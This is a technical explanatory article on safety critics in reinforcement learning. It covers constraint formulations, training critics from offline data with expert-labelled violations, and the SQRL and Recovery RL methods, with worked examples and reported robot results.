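# Safety critics trained on offline data with expert-defined constraints

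## Background: constraints, recorded data and what an expert can supply

A safety critic is a learned function that estimates how likely an action is to violate a constraint, either immediately or later. A constraint is a condition that a robot or program must not violate while it works. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the consequences of its actions. Researchers can train a safety critic on the machine's own mistakes, or on a record of earlier behaviour in which someone who knows the constraint has marked or acted out violations. With a record, the machine makes far fewer mistakes during training, but the critic depends on what that person marked, showed or left out.

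### States, actions and forecasts

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the basic set-up as an agent interacting with an environment. At each step, the agent observes a state $s$ and chooses an action $a$. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward $r$, a number that scores the step. The agent's policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run of the task, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in that run. In the usual mathematical model, the Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the current state and action.

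*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020), for example, uses a simulated task in which a robot arm has to grasp and lift a red block without toppling any of the blocks. The state describes the scene, and an action moves the gripper a little or opens or closes it. The reward is −1 at every step until the arm has lifted the red block, then 0, and the episode ends, so the arm gets a higher total reward by lifting the block sooner.

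An agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of rewards over an episode. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 usually shrinks later rewards:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

where $H$ is the last step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward twenty steps away counts for about 12% of its face value. The Q-function turns the return into a forecast attached to a single action. In their tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Levine, Kumar and colleagues define it as

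$$Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t'=t}^{H}\gamma^{t'-t}\, r(s_{t'},a_{t'})\;\middle|\; s_t,a_t\right]$$

$Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)$ is the return from taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on, averaged over everything that might happen. The superscript $\pi$ shows that the value depends on the policy. For example, a sideways nudge has a different value if a careful policy takes over afterwards than if a clumsy one does. This average usually can't be computed exactly, so a neural network, called the "critic", learns to approximate it from samples. A safety critic, written $Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)$, makes the same kind of forecast for violations instead of rewards.

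Violations are kept apart from the reward because reward alone can favor an unsafe run. Thananjeyan and colleagues end an episode at the first violation, after which no more rewards arrive. Taken literally, this means that an arm that knocks a block over at step 3 collects about −3, while an arm that lifts the red block cleanly at step 20 collects about −20, so the run with the accident scores higher. A designer could subtract a penalty for each fall, but would have to choose its size, and a large enough gain in speed could still outweigh it. A constraint rules out that trade, or at least puts an explicit limit on it.

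### A budget on cost and a limit on probability

The standard model for such problems is the constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book of that name. It adds a cost function $c(s,a)$ and a limit on the cost to an ordinary Markov decision process. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the cost can be an indicator of being in an unsafe set or a continuous function of distance to the constraint boundary. Thananjeyan and colleagues use the indicator because yes-or-no labels are easier to provide than graded costs. For the blocks, $c = 1$ if any object has tilted by 15 degrees or more, and $c = 0$ otherwise.

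The limit comes in several forms, and they do not mean the same thing. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out seven. The most common is a budget $\kappa$ on expected total cost:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma_c^{\,t}\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \kappa$$

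Here $\gamma_c$ is a separate discount for costs. Part of the appeal is convenience: the cost has the same mathematical form as the return, so methods for estimating one carry over to the other. A different form limits the probability that an episode contains any violation at all:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\big[\text{some } s_t \text{ violates the constraint}\big] \le \delta$$

Suppose the arm keeps working after a block has tipped, and the cost is 1 for every step on which any block is tilted past 15 degrees. Under policy A, a block falls in one run out of a hundred and stays down for the last 50 steps. Under policy B, a block rocks past 15 degrees for a single step in half of the runs, then settles back. Without discounting, both policies have an expected cost of 0.5, so both meet a budget of 0.5, but the probability of a violation is 1% under A and 50% under B. Which policy is preferable depends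 on whether the harm comes from the tipping itself or from the time a block spends tipped, and the budget doesn't specify which.

The probability of at least one violation cannot exceed the expected number of violating steps, so an undiscounted budget of 0.01 also guarantees a violation probability of at most 1%. Wachi and colleagues call the budget a conservative approximation because it can rule out policies that the probability limit would allow, such as policy A. If the episode ends at the first violation, as in *Recovery RL*, it contains at most one violation, so the two quantities are equal without discounting.

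The guarantee no longer holds when the sum is discounted. If $\gamma_c = 0.9$ and the task ends at the first fall, a fall at step 44 adds less than 0.01 to the discounted sum. A policy that always topples a block can therefore meet a budget of 0.01 if it does so at step 44 or later.

Both forms also apply to whole episodes, averaged over many runs. A policy can therefore keep to its budget in expectation and still take isolated unsafe actions. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this gap by setting a separate cost limit on each action when it is executed. The strictest formulations in the survey by Wachi and colleagues require every step to stay within its limit with probability 1, which is safer but usually lowers reward.

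### Why learn from a record

In ordinary, online reinforcement learning, the agent gathers its own data by repeatedly acting, observing what follows and adjusting its policy. When the task has a constraint, the agent may violate it while learning. The arm starts with no data on which nudges tip a block, and the direct way to get that data is to tip some. Thananjeyan and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to take a carton of milk out of a fridge. If it tips the carton, it cannot go on learning until somebody wipes up the milk and puts the carton back. In driving or in a factory, the consequences can be far more serious. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Koirala, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) lists costly damage, disrupted operations and danger to human life.

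A method can produce a safe policy yet do a good deal of harm during training. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) observe in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* that most deep safe-learning methods aim for safety after training and ignore constraint violations during it. A person or a corrective system can screen the agent's actions while it learns, but many algorithms need so many trials that this supervision becomes expensive.

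In offline reinforcement learning, the learner runs no trials and works only from a fixed dataset of transitions $(s, a, s', r)$, each consisting of a state, the action taken there, the next state and the reward. For a safety problem, each transition also includes a cost $c$. The policy that produced the data is called the behaviour policy, $\pi_\beta$. It is often unknown and often a mixture of several policies. For the arm, the data might come from a human operator with a joystick, a scripted controller, an earlier version of the robot, or all of these on different days.

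According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), an off-policy method can learn from data collected by any policy but often keeps collecting more, while a strictly offline method never collects more.

Wachi and colleagues conclude that offline training poses essentially no risk, because the agent does not touch the real environment while it learns. This is true of the training, but someone or something still had to topple the blocks to record the violations, though perhaps under supervision or in a simulator. The conclusion also doesn't cover what happens once the trained policy starts to act. Koirala and colleagues warn that a static dataset may not represent the situations the agent will later meet. The extent to which it does is the dataset's coverage. If every recorded push came from the left, the critic still returns a value for a push from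 the right, but no recorded push supports that value, and an offline learner cannot try the push to check it, as an online learner could. The critic's error on such a state-action pair is called extrapolation error.

Errors of this kind do more damage in a cost forecast than in a reward forecast, as Liu and colleagues point out in their work on the decision transformer. A learner needs only the right ranking to pick the most rewarding action, and an error that shifts all the forecasts equally doesn't change the ranking. A constraint, however, compares the forecast with a fixed limit, so a small underestimate lets unsafe behaviour through and a small overestimate makes the policy needlessly conservative.

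### What an expert can supply

A record of an arm's movements does not by itself identify which of them were wrong. That information comes from an expert, meaning whoever defines the constraint, supplies the labels or produces the demonstrations. An expert need not be a person. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023), a collection of simulated tasks, uses "expert policies" trained by reinforcement learning under various cost limits. Each dataset has a column of costs that marks the violations.

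The most complete constraint an expert can supply is a written rule that a computer can check on any state, recorded or not, such as the 15-degree tilt limit. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a constraint explicit if it has a formula of this kind, and implicit if no accurate formula exists and a learned function has to do the checking. Checking a rule also requires measurements. A simulator can report the exact tilt of every block, but a physical robot may have only a camera. For their experiments on a real surgical robot, Thananjeyan and colleagues trained a neural network to classify whether the robot was in collision from its current readings and joint position. A rule about states also covers only the present. A block that has tilted 14 degrees and is falling hasn't broken the rule yet, and a critic is meant to catch such cases.

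Labels on recorded behaviour give less information. A constraint label marks a recorded state, step or trajectory as violating or not, without giving the reasons. For example, someone watching video of the arm might flag the frames in which a block falls over. A critic can train on these labels alone. Thananjeyan and colleagues assume access to the labels $c_t$ on the transitions, not to the function that generates them. New behaviour needs new labels, or a classifier that generalises from the old ones. A label on a whole trajectory shows only that something in it was forbidden, while a label on a single step also shows when it happened.

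An expert can also break the constraint on purpose. To collect violations for the block task, Thananjeyan and colleagues steered the gripper towards the red block with a simple controller and added random noise to its commands once it was close enough to make toppling likely. In their navigation tasks, they drove the agent into the nearest obstacle. These demonstrations don't have to complete the task. They provide examples of the events a critic has to predict, which a competent operator would almost never produce. A rule or labels are still needed to mark when the block toppled. The same person or program may both choose what the dataset contains and decide what counts as a violation in it, but these two jobs are open to different kinds of mistakes.

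The last kind of input is a set of unlabelled demonstrations of safe behaviour, such as fifty trajectories in which an operator lifts the red block cleanly. The learner has to infer the constraint from what the operator avoided. *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (2023) addresses this problem, which is called constraint inference. If the gripper never passed behind the blue block, passing there may be forbidden, or it may just have been a detour. When the constraint is already known and needs no inference, safe demonstrations can serve the more modest purpose of giving a controller safe starting trajectories to improve on.

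### Two meanings of "online"

When a safety method learns "online", the word can refer to either of two things, and papers do not always make clear which.

The agent may update its critic from new experience while the definition of a violation stays fixed. *Recovery RL* trains the critic first on the offline dataset and then after every step the robot takes. Suppose the arm nudges a blue block that it never touched in the offline data, and the block tips past 15 degrees. The tilt check returns 1, and training raises the estimated risk of that nudge. The critic has learned that the nudge can lead to a fall, but the 15-degree rule is unchanged and could have labeled the tipped state before the arm ever reached it.

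The agent may instead learn what is forbidden while it acts, which is called online constraint learning. Suppose there is no tilt rule, and a person presses a stop button when the arm squeezes a block hard against the wall of the tray. No block has toppled, and nothing in the system had prohibited squeezing, so the agent has to work out whether the person objected to the force, the speed, the wall or that particular block. The evidence can come from people who react to the agent's current behaviour or from violations that the agent discovers by committing them.

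The distinction between being given a rule and learning one is not perfectly sharp. A critic that receives only labels never has the rule in written form, so each new label also gives it a little information about where the boundary between safe and unsafe states lies. The practical difference is whether a settled standard already exists that can label the next state. An agent can also learn a rule entirely offline. For example, it can infer a constraint from fifty recorded lifts, then train a critic under that constraint without moving a single block.

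## What a safety critic estimates and how it is used

A safety critic uses constraint labels, each describing one state at one moment, to predict what will follow an action. Such predictions predate the term "safety critic". Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, considered systems such as a chemical plant that can explode if its temperature or pressure gets too high. They thought it inappropriate to treat an explosion as a reduction in the plant's yield, especially where lives are at stake. They therefore gave each state a separate number, its risk, defined as the probability that a run from that state under a given policy ends in an "error state". Fulkerson, Littman and Keim had outlined the opposite measure, the probability of reaching a goal, in 1998.

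Geibel and Wysotzki then wrote this risk as a sum of costs. The step that ends a run in an error state has a cost of 1, and every other step has a cost of 0. The total is 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise, so its average over many runs is the probability of failure. Any algorithm that can learn an expected return can therefore learn this risk. Today's safety critics use the same sum, but they discount future costs and estimate the result with a neural network.

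### The critic's equation

Let $c(s) = 1$ if state $s$ violates the constraint, and $c(s) = 0$ otherwise. Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ afterwards, and let $N$ be the number of steps until the first violation. The critic estimates the average of $\gamma^N$:

$$Q^{\pi}_{\text{risk}}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\gamma^{N}\mid s,a\big]=\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{n}\,\mathbb{P}_{\pi}(N=n\mid s,a)$$

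A violation now counts as 1, a violation $n$ steps away counts as $\gamma^n$, and a run without a violation counts as 0. With $\gamma = 1$, the expected sum is the probability that a violation ever happens.

If $s$ is itself a violation, then $N = 0$ and the value is 1, whatever the action. If it isn't, at least one step has to pass first, so $N$ is one more than the count from the next state $s'$, and that extra step multiplies the value by $\gamma$. A single line covers both cases:

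$$Q^{\pi}_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = c(s) + \big(1-c(s)\big)\,\gamma\;\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a),\;a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s')}\big[Q^{\pi}_{\text{risk}}(s',a')\big]$$

This is a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of an action through the value of the next action. The factor $1-c(s)$ removes the future term once a violation has happened, because the episode ends there. The expectation averages over the next state, drawn from the environment's transition probabilities $P$, and over the policy's next action. Because the label $c(s)$ depends only on the state, the effect of an action appears only one step later. In a state that is not yet a violation, no action can have a value above $\gamma$.

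A neural network $Q_\phi$, with parameters $\phi$, learns to satisfy the equation from recorded transitions. For each transition, the learner computes a target $y$ from the right-hand side and adjusts $\phi$ to reduce the squared error:

$$L(\phi)=\big(Q_{\phi}(s,a)-y\big)^2,\qquad y=c(s)+\big(1-c(s)\big)\,\gamma\,Q_{\bar\phi}(s',a')$$

The squared error suits this purpose because predicting the mean minimises it. If the same push topples a block at once in three runs out of ten and is harmless otherwise, the best prediction is $0.3\gamma$. The bar in $Q_{\bar\phi}$ marks the target network, a copy of the critic whose parameters lag behind. Without the copy, every update to the critic would also change the target of that update.

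These targets carry information about a violation back to earlier steps, one step per round of updates. This requires at least one step in the data to be labeled as a violation. If the recording always stops just before the block falls, every label is 0, and a critic that returns 0 everywhere satisfies the equation perfectly.

### A corridor with an edge

An agent moves along a corridor of three cells, H, A and B, with an edge X beyond B. Stepping onto X violates the constraint. The agent can move toward X or away from it, but moving away in H leaves it in H. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.8, and a filter blocks any action whose critic score is above 0.3.

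Suppose the policy always walks toward X. Then

$$Q(\text{B},\text{toward})=0.8\times 1=0.8$$
$$Q(\text{A},\text{toward})=0.8\times 0.8=0.64$$
$$Q(\text{B},\text{away})=0.8\times 0.64=0.512$$

The retreat from B scores 0.512 because this policy turns round in A and walks straight back. The filter therefore blocks every action in the corridor, including the retreat. If the policy instead retreats after the action being scored, $Q(\text{B},\text{away}) = 0$, and the filter blocks only the step over the edge. A policy that chooses each step by coin toss gives a result between these two.

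| Action | Policy afterwards: always toward X | Coin toss | Always away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B, toward | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B, away | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0 |
| A, toward | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0 |
| A, away | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0 |
| H, toward | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0 |
| H, away | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Actions blocked at 0.3 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

All three columns use the same edge, labels, discount and threshold, and each is a correct forecast for its own policy. Errors arise when a filter uses the forecast for one policy to judge another policy's actions. This is easy to do by accident with recorded data, because the steps after a retreat come from whoever was acting at the time.

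### What the discount does to the threshold

A threshold of 0.3 corresponds to a 30% chance of a violation only if $\gamma = 1$. For example, the walker who always heads for the edge will certainly fall, yet the critic gives moving away in H a score of only 0.41. Geibel and Wysotzki interpret $1-\gamma$ as the probability that the process stops at each step. The critic then estimates the probability that a violation occurs before the process stops. With $\gamma = 0.8$, the process lasts five steps on average.

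SQRL, a 2020 method described below, uses a default discount of 0.7 and a default threshold of 0.1. As with a discounted budget, the critic can miss a fall that is several steps away. A fall that is certain to happen seven steps later scores $0.7^7 \approx 0.08$, which is below the threshold. This does no harm if the agent can still avoid the fall six steps ahead, when the score rises above the threshold. But if the agent is already in an infeasible state, one from which it can no longer avoid the violation, the critic detects the danger too late. The critic can also miss small, repeated risks. A walking robot with a 1% chance of falling at every step scores only about 0.02, but it is more than 99% likely to fall within 500 steps.

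Discounting biases estimates downward, so a critic that predicts violations understates the danger, and one that predicts success is too pessimistic. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the true probability of reaching a goal safely with estimates from a discounted equation, and a compensation factor makes those estimates much less conservative.

Without the discount, a critic would return 1 for every action and couldn't rank them, because the coin-tossing agent will eventually fall from any cell if it walks for long enough. *EigenSafe* (2025) instead scores each state-action pair by an eigenfunction of the process, which roughly compares how likely different pairs are to lead to a long safe run. Most critics accept the discount, which also makes repeated updates shrink the error and lead to a single solution.

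### Functions that look similar

A classifier of single states can supply the labels $c(s)$, but it doesn't forecast later violations as a safety critic does. It would return "no violation" for H, A and B, since none of them is the edge.

A critic of cumulative cost also looks ahead, but it lacks the factor $1-c(s)$, so it keeps adding costs after the first violation. If the agent stayed on X forever at a cost of 1 per step, the step from B would have a value of $0.8 + 0.8^2 + \dots = 4$, compared with 0.8 for the safety critic. The output is therefore not a probability, even a discounted one. A cost critic suits harms that accumulate, such as wear on a motor.

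Control engineers have long used value functions of another kind. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, explain Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, which starts from a margin $l(s)$, typically a signed distance that is negative inside the forbidden region. For a system without randomness, the value of an action is the smallest margin the agent will ever have if it takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible:

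$$Q_s(s,a)=\min\Big\{\,l(s),\ \max_{a'}Q_s(s',a')\Big\}$$

Suppose the margin is 3 in H, 2 in A, 1 in B and −1 on X. From B, stepping toward X then has a value of −1 and retreating has a value of +1, so the sign distinguishes the unsafe action from the safe one. The equation contains no policy because the maximum picks the best next action. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) expresses the difference in terms of sets. The states from which a particular policy stays safe are a subset, often a strict one, of the states from which some policy could stay safe. In the corridor, that subset is empty for the agent that always walks toward X, while the full set contains H, A and B.

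Building the best later behaviour into the value is attractive but has drawbacks. Defining a margin demands more of the expert than giving a yes-or-no label. The maximum also relies on the values of actions that may be missing from the fixed dataset, and the critic's estimates are least reliable for those actions. The learned versions need a discount too. *λ-Reachability* (2026) explains that repeated updates of the undiscounted equation don't reliably shrink the error.

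In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) train a critic of this kind with the signs reversed, so it predicts peak harm. They call the result a practical estimate rather than a formal certificate because of the discount and because the network only approximates the solution.

A control barrier function is similar but less strictly defined. It is a function $h$ that is non-negative on a chosen safe region and for which the agent always has some action that keeps $h$ from falling too fast. For example, the rule might let $h$ fall by at most half in one step, so that it never drops below zero. Many functions can meet such a condition for the same system, and the regions they certify are often smaller than the largest safe one. If the function and the model of the system are both correct, they prove that the agent can stay safe. Finding such a function is hard, and Wang and colleagues know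 of no general method.

### Blocking, handing over, penalising

The most direct use of a safety critic is to filter proposed actions. The policy proposes several, the filter discards those that score above the threshold $\varepsilon$, and the agent takes one of the rest. Another design changes the proposed action just enough to satisfy the constraint. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) does this with a closed-form formula and several critics. When the critics' estimates differ more, the formula allows a larger violation of the constraint and corrects the action less. This keeps the agent moving, whereas pessimistic critics make the agent more cautious when uncertainty is higher.

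A filter also needs a rule for states in which every action scores too high. In the corridor, the critic for the agent that always walks toward X scores both actions too high in every cell. The usual rule is to take the action with the lowest score, which works here because moving away from X always scores lower. Zhang and colleagues train their filter to tend toward the action with the least predicted harm when none is acceptable. When their humanoid robot was pushed hard near a protected area, it gave up its balance and fell away from the area. In an ordinary walking task in simulation, the filtered robot reached a safety rate of 99.95% and kept 97% of the return it earned without the filter.

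The system can also hand control to a second policy instead of choosing among the first policy's suggestions. In *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan and colleagues), a recovery policy trained to minimise the critic's value takes over when the task policy's proposed action scores above the threshold. The task policy can then be trained only to maximise reward. Wang and colleagues note that switching at the boundary of the safe region produces jerky, erratic motion when the task policy keeps pushing toward that boundary.

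Switching also depends on a threshold that the user fixes in advance, but the critic's errors vary from state to state. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) compares each prediction with the target that can be computed one step later, and accounts for the size of these errors when deciding whether to switch.

The critic can also shape the policy during training without blocking anything. The learner adds a term to the objective:

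$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[r(s,a)+\nu\,\big(\varepsilon-Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)\big)\Big]$$

The weight $\nu$ is a Lagrange multiplier, which the learner raises while the risk is above $\varepsilon$ and lowers while it is below. With $\nu = 2$, the penalty for stepping over the edge from B is 1.6 larger than for a riskless retreat. A policy in training would therefore still step over the edge for an extra reward of 2, until $\nu$ grows large enough for the extra penalty to exceed that reward. Zhang and colleagues point out that the reward and safety objectives can conflict when they train the same policy, and that adjusting the weight during training makes the optimisation unstable.

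Geibel and Wysotzki used an earlier form of this weighting. They began with a policy that only minimised risk, then gave reward more and more weight until the risk of some state exceeded the limit. They tested this in a small grid world where moves went astray 21% of the time, with a risk limit of 0.13. The policy that only maximised reward raised the average value from 0.442 to 0.46 but pushed two more states over the limit. Their algorithm stopped at a compromise that kept both states within the limit. The agent learned online, from simulated or actual experience.

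### SQRL and its two phases

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) presents Safety Q-functions for RL (SQRL), a method that combines a learned filter with a Lagrangian penalty. SQRL is meant to let an agent make mistakes where they do little harm, then learn a harder task with fewer mistakes.

In the pretraining phase, the agent practises an easier task in an environment that tolerates failure. It explores widely, and an indicator marks whether each state is a failure. The agent also seeks out actions that score just below the threshold, because these reveal the most about where the boundary lies. In the fine-tuning phase, it trains on the target task with the critic. The filter screens its actions, and the penalty steers the policy toward actions that the filter would accept.

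In Srinivasan and colleagues' pretraining, the agent collects its own failures instead of using a fixed expert dataset, though they mention records of past accidents as a possible source of experience. The expert contributes only the indicator and the choice of an environment where failures are tolerable.

Srinivasan and colleagues train the critic under the filtered policy, using only recent runs collected with the filter switched on. Early in training the agent acts almost at random, so without the filter, a reckless step often follows a cautious one, and the critic learns to score the cautious step as dangerous. If the filter also screens the later steps, the critic can learn to score the cautious step as safe.

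The critic in their experiments differs slightly from the one in the theory, as they disclose in an appendix. When they compute the target $y$, they sample the next action $a'$ from the unfiltered policy, because early in training the critic rejects nearly every action. For an agent that still prefers to walk toward X, the target for retreating from B is then 0.512 again. The penalty narrows the gap between the two critics as the policy itself becomes safer.

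All the experiments were in simulation. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent fell in about 1% of the time during fine-tuning. A four-legged robot that had practised walking at 0.3 metres per second learned to walk at 0.4 and fell about 5% of the time. With the same learning algorithm but no critic, it fell roughly three times as often. A robot hand rotating a cube dropped it less often with SQRL than with any other method tested, although it rotated the cube better with the algorithm that had no critic.

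In the navigation task, the threshold also controlled how cautious the agent was. The agent walked around the pits at a threshold of 0.05 and took the bridge at 0.2. These failure rates exclude pretraining, which lasted half a million steps for the walking robot and during which it was expected to fall.

### The safety theorem

Srinivasan and colleagues also prove, under four assumptions, that every policy the agent uses during fine-tuning keeps its discounted probability of failure below $\varepsilon$. They say that they don't make these assumptions in the experiments.

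1. The critic returns the true discounted failure probability for every state and action the agent has experienced.
2. The probability that an action leads to an unsafe state is either zero or greater than $\varepsilon$.
3. The pretraining data cover the states and actions that the agent meets during fine-tuning.
4. In every safe state, some action has a non-zero chance of leading to another safe state.

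A neural network trained on a finite sample won't satisfy the assumption of a perfect critic, and the change of task adds to its error. In one experiment, the robot's feet had 25% more friction in fine-tuning than in pretraining, so even a critic that was exactly right in pretraining would be somewhat wrong in fine-tuning.

The assumption about probabilities excludes slight dangers, such as the robot with a 1% chance of falling at each step, so it suits hazards like a cliff better than hazards like a slippery floor. It is also slightly too weak for the proof because it doesn't account for the discount factor.

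Suppose an agent can work carefully, with no risk of failure, or quickly, with a 12% chance of failure each time, and that it stays in the same state unless it fails. Let the limit be $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and the discount factor $\gamma = 0.7$, for which the 12% risk satisfies the assumption. If the agent acts quickly once and carefully afterwards, its discounted failure probability is $0.7 \times 0.12 = 0.084$. This is below $\varepsilon$, so the quick action passes the filter. An agent that prefers speed will then choose the quick action every time, which raises its discounted failure probability to 0.22, more than twice the limit.

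Retraining the critic on this new behaviour starts a cycle. The quick action now scores 0.22, so the filter blocks it. The agent becomes careful, the score drops back to 0.084, and the filter allows the quick action again. Whether the filter always allows or always blocks the quick action here, a critic trained on the resulting behaviour gives a score that calls for the opposite decision. Rao and colleagues analyse a related loop between a safety critic and the policy that depends on it. A tiny change in the values can completely change the policy's choice, so they cannot assume that repeated updates will converge, and they update the critic on a faster timescale than the values that determine the policy.

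Requiring every non-zero probability to exceed $\varepsilon/\gamma$, about 14% here, would fix the example. The filter would then block every action with any chance of immediate failure, but the theorem would hold only in environments with no small risks.

The assumption that a safe action always exists fails for almost anything with momentum, such as a block that is already falling. As worded, it is also too weak when outcomes are random, since an action with a 1% chance of a safe outcome and a 99% chance of a fall would satisfy it. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) uses a more careful condition for systems without randomness. Whenever the filter accepts an action, it must also accept at least one action in the next state. Infeasible states may exist under this condition, as long as the filter never lets the agent enter one.

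It is hard to check in advance whether the training data covers the states the agent will reach in the target task, because the task requires the agent to do something new. A robot that has only walked at 0.3 metres per second has little experience of the states it passes through at 0.4. SQRL can reduce this problem by exploring more during pretraining, but the robot falls more often. With a fixed dataset, coverage depends on what people chose to record.

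## Pretraining a critic on recorded violations

In SQRL, the agent collects its own failures before it starts on the target task. *Recovery RL*, also from 2020, replaces this phase with a fixed dataset that includes deliberately caused violations. Thananjeyan and colleagues wanted a limited number of controlled accidents to replace the many uncontrolled ones a robot would otherwise have while learning.

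### Two policies and one critic

In Recovery RL, the critic's score determines whether the task policy or the recovery policy controls the robot at each step.

The offline dataset consists of transitions with constraint labels, $(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1},c_t)$. The critic is trained without rewards, so the recordings can come from any task in the same environment. The learner fits the critic to the dataset for 10,000 updates, using the squared error described earlier. It trains two copies of the critic and uses the higher of their estimates, so an underestimate by one copy has less effect.

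The target for each update includes the score of the next action, which the learner draws from the agent's current policy instead of the recording. The recorded controller was built to crash, so if the target used its next actions, the critic would give a high score to almost every action near an obstacle, like the corridor critic for the agent that always walks toward the edge.

The recovery policy learns from the same data and comes in two versions. The model-free version is a network that outputs an action, and each update shifts this action to lower the critic's score. The model-based version uses a dynamics model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The policy simulates many action sequences with this model, adds up the critic's scores along each, and looks for the sequence with the lowest total.

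Once the task begins, the critic scores each action that the task policy proposes. If the score is above the threshold, SQRL keeps drawing actions from the task policy until one passes. Recovery RL instead switches immediately to the recovery policy's action without checking it.

The switch creates a problem for the task policy. Suppose the arm proposes a hard push against the red block, the critic scores it at 0.6, and the recovery policy raises the gripper instead. If the learner stores this step as "raised the gripper, reward −1", the task policy learns nothing about proposing a hard push and may keep proposing it. Recovery RL therefore relabels the action, storing the step for the task policy as "hard push, reward −1", followed by the state that the recovery action produced. The task policy then learns that proposing the push doesn't help it complete the task.

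The critic's dataset must record the action the robot actually took. If it recorded the proposed action instead, the critic would learn that hard pushes leave every block standing, when in fact the recovery policy had replaced each of those pushes with its own action. After every step, the learner adds the new transition to both datasets and updates the critic and the policies.

### Staged accidents

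Scripts served as the expert, producing violations by driving the agent into obstacles or moving the gripper erratically near the blocks. In the navigation tasks, each recording started from a random position. On the physical robot, half of the recordings started on the left side of the workspace and half on the right, to reduce extrapolation errors.

| Task | Recorded transitions | Violating states | Share |
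| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Navigation 1 | 8,000 | 455 | 5.7% |
| Navigation 2 | 8,000 | 778 | 9.7% |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 11.6% |
| Maze, from images | 20,000 | 3,466 | 17.3% |
| Object extraction (blocks) | 20,000 | 363 | 1.8% |
| Blocks with a moving arm in the way | 20,000 | 896 | 4.5% |
| Physical robot, from images | 6,000 | 649 | 10.8% |

Even in a dataset made to show violations, most states violate no constraint. Many of these states are still useful because they come before a violation, and the critic has to learn which actions lead to one.

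Thananjeyan and colleagues say that the data should ideally show many different ways to violate the constraint. Their scripts probably don't produce that variety, because a controller that always heads for the nearest obstacle will mostly produce direct hits, and few cases in which the robot clips an obstacle on its way somewhere else.

In the two block tasks, a controller also recorded 1,000 transitions of successful lifts, which gave the task policy a head start. All the methods compared received these transitions.

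### Results in simulation and on a robot

Thananjeyan and colleagues judge each method by the ratio of successes to violations over the whole of training:

$$\frac{\text{task successes}+1}{\text{constraint violations}+1}$$

The ratio combines successes and violations into one number, but a user may weigh the two differently. An agent with 100 successes and no violations scores 101, while one with 1,000 successes and 20 violations scores about 48. Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned every method to maximise this ratio and also report the raw counts.

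In the six simulated tasks, Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best earlier method. The comparison included SQRL, three other methods that add the critic's score to the training objective, a method that subtracts a fixed penalty for each violation, and an agent that ignored the constraint. Every method with a critic pretrained it on the same data, so the gap between Recovery RL and the other methods with critics reflects the benefit of a separate recovery policy. It doesn't show how much that data helped.

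In the basic block task, the model-based version of Recovery RL lifted the red block more often than any other method and had the fewest violations. The model-free version did much worse. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning ahead compensates for some of the critic's errors. With the moving arm in the way, Recovery RL had fewer successes than the next best method.

The physical test used the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot whose cables make its movements imprecise. The robot had to bring its tip within 2 millimetres of a target without touching any 3D-printed obstacles, using only images from an overhead camera. Recovery RL's ratio was three times that of the next best method. This evidence is weaker than the simulation results because each method had only three runs and Recovery RL was compared with only two others, one of which ignored the constraint.

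### What each part contributed

To measure the value of the recordings, Thananjeyan and colleagues removed parts of the method in the basic block task. Performance fell sharply without pretraining, but much less when they kept pretraining and stopped updating the critic and recovery policy afterwards. This suggests that, in this task, the critic learned most of what it needed from the recordings. Without relabelling, the agent rarely completed the task.

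Recovery RL still did well when the dataset was cut from 20,000 transitions to 1,000, and got significantly worse only below that. If the smaller dataset had the same share of violations as the full one, it contained about 18 violating states. This is encouraging for anyone who has to cause violations deliberately to collect data, but the result comes from a single simulated task with one kind of violation.

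### Alarms that came late or not at all

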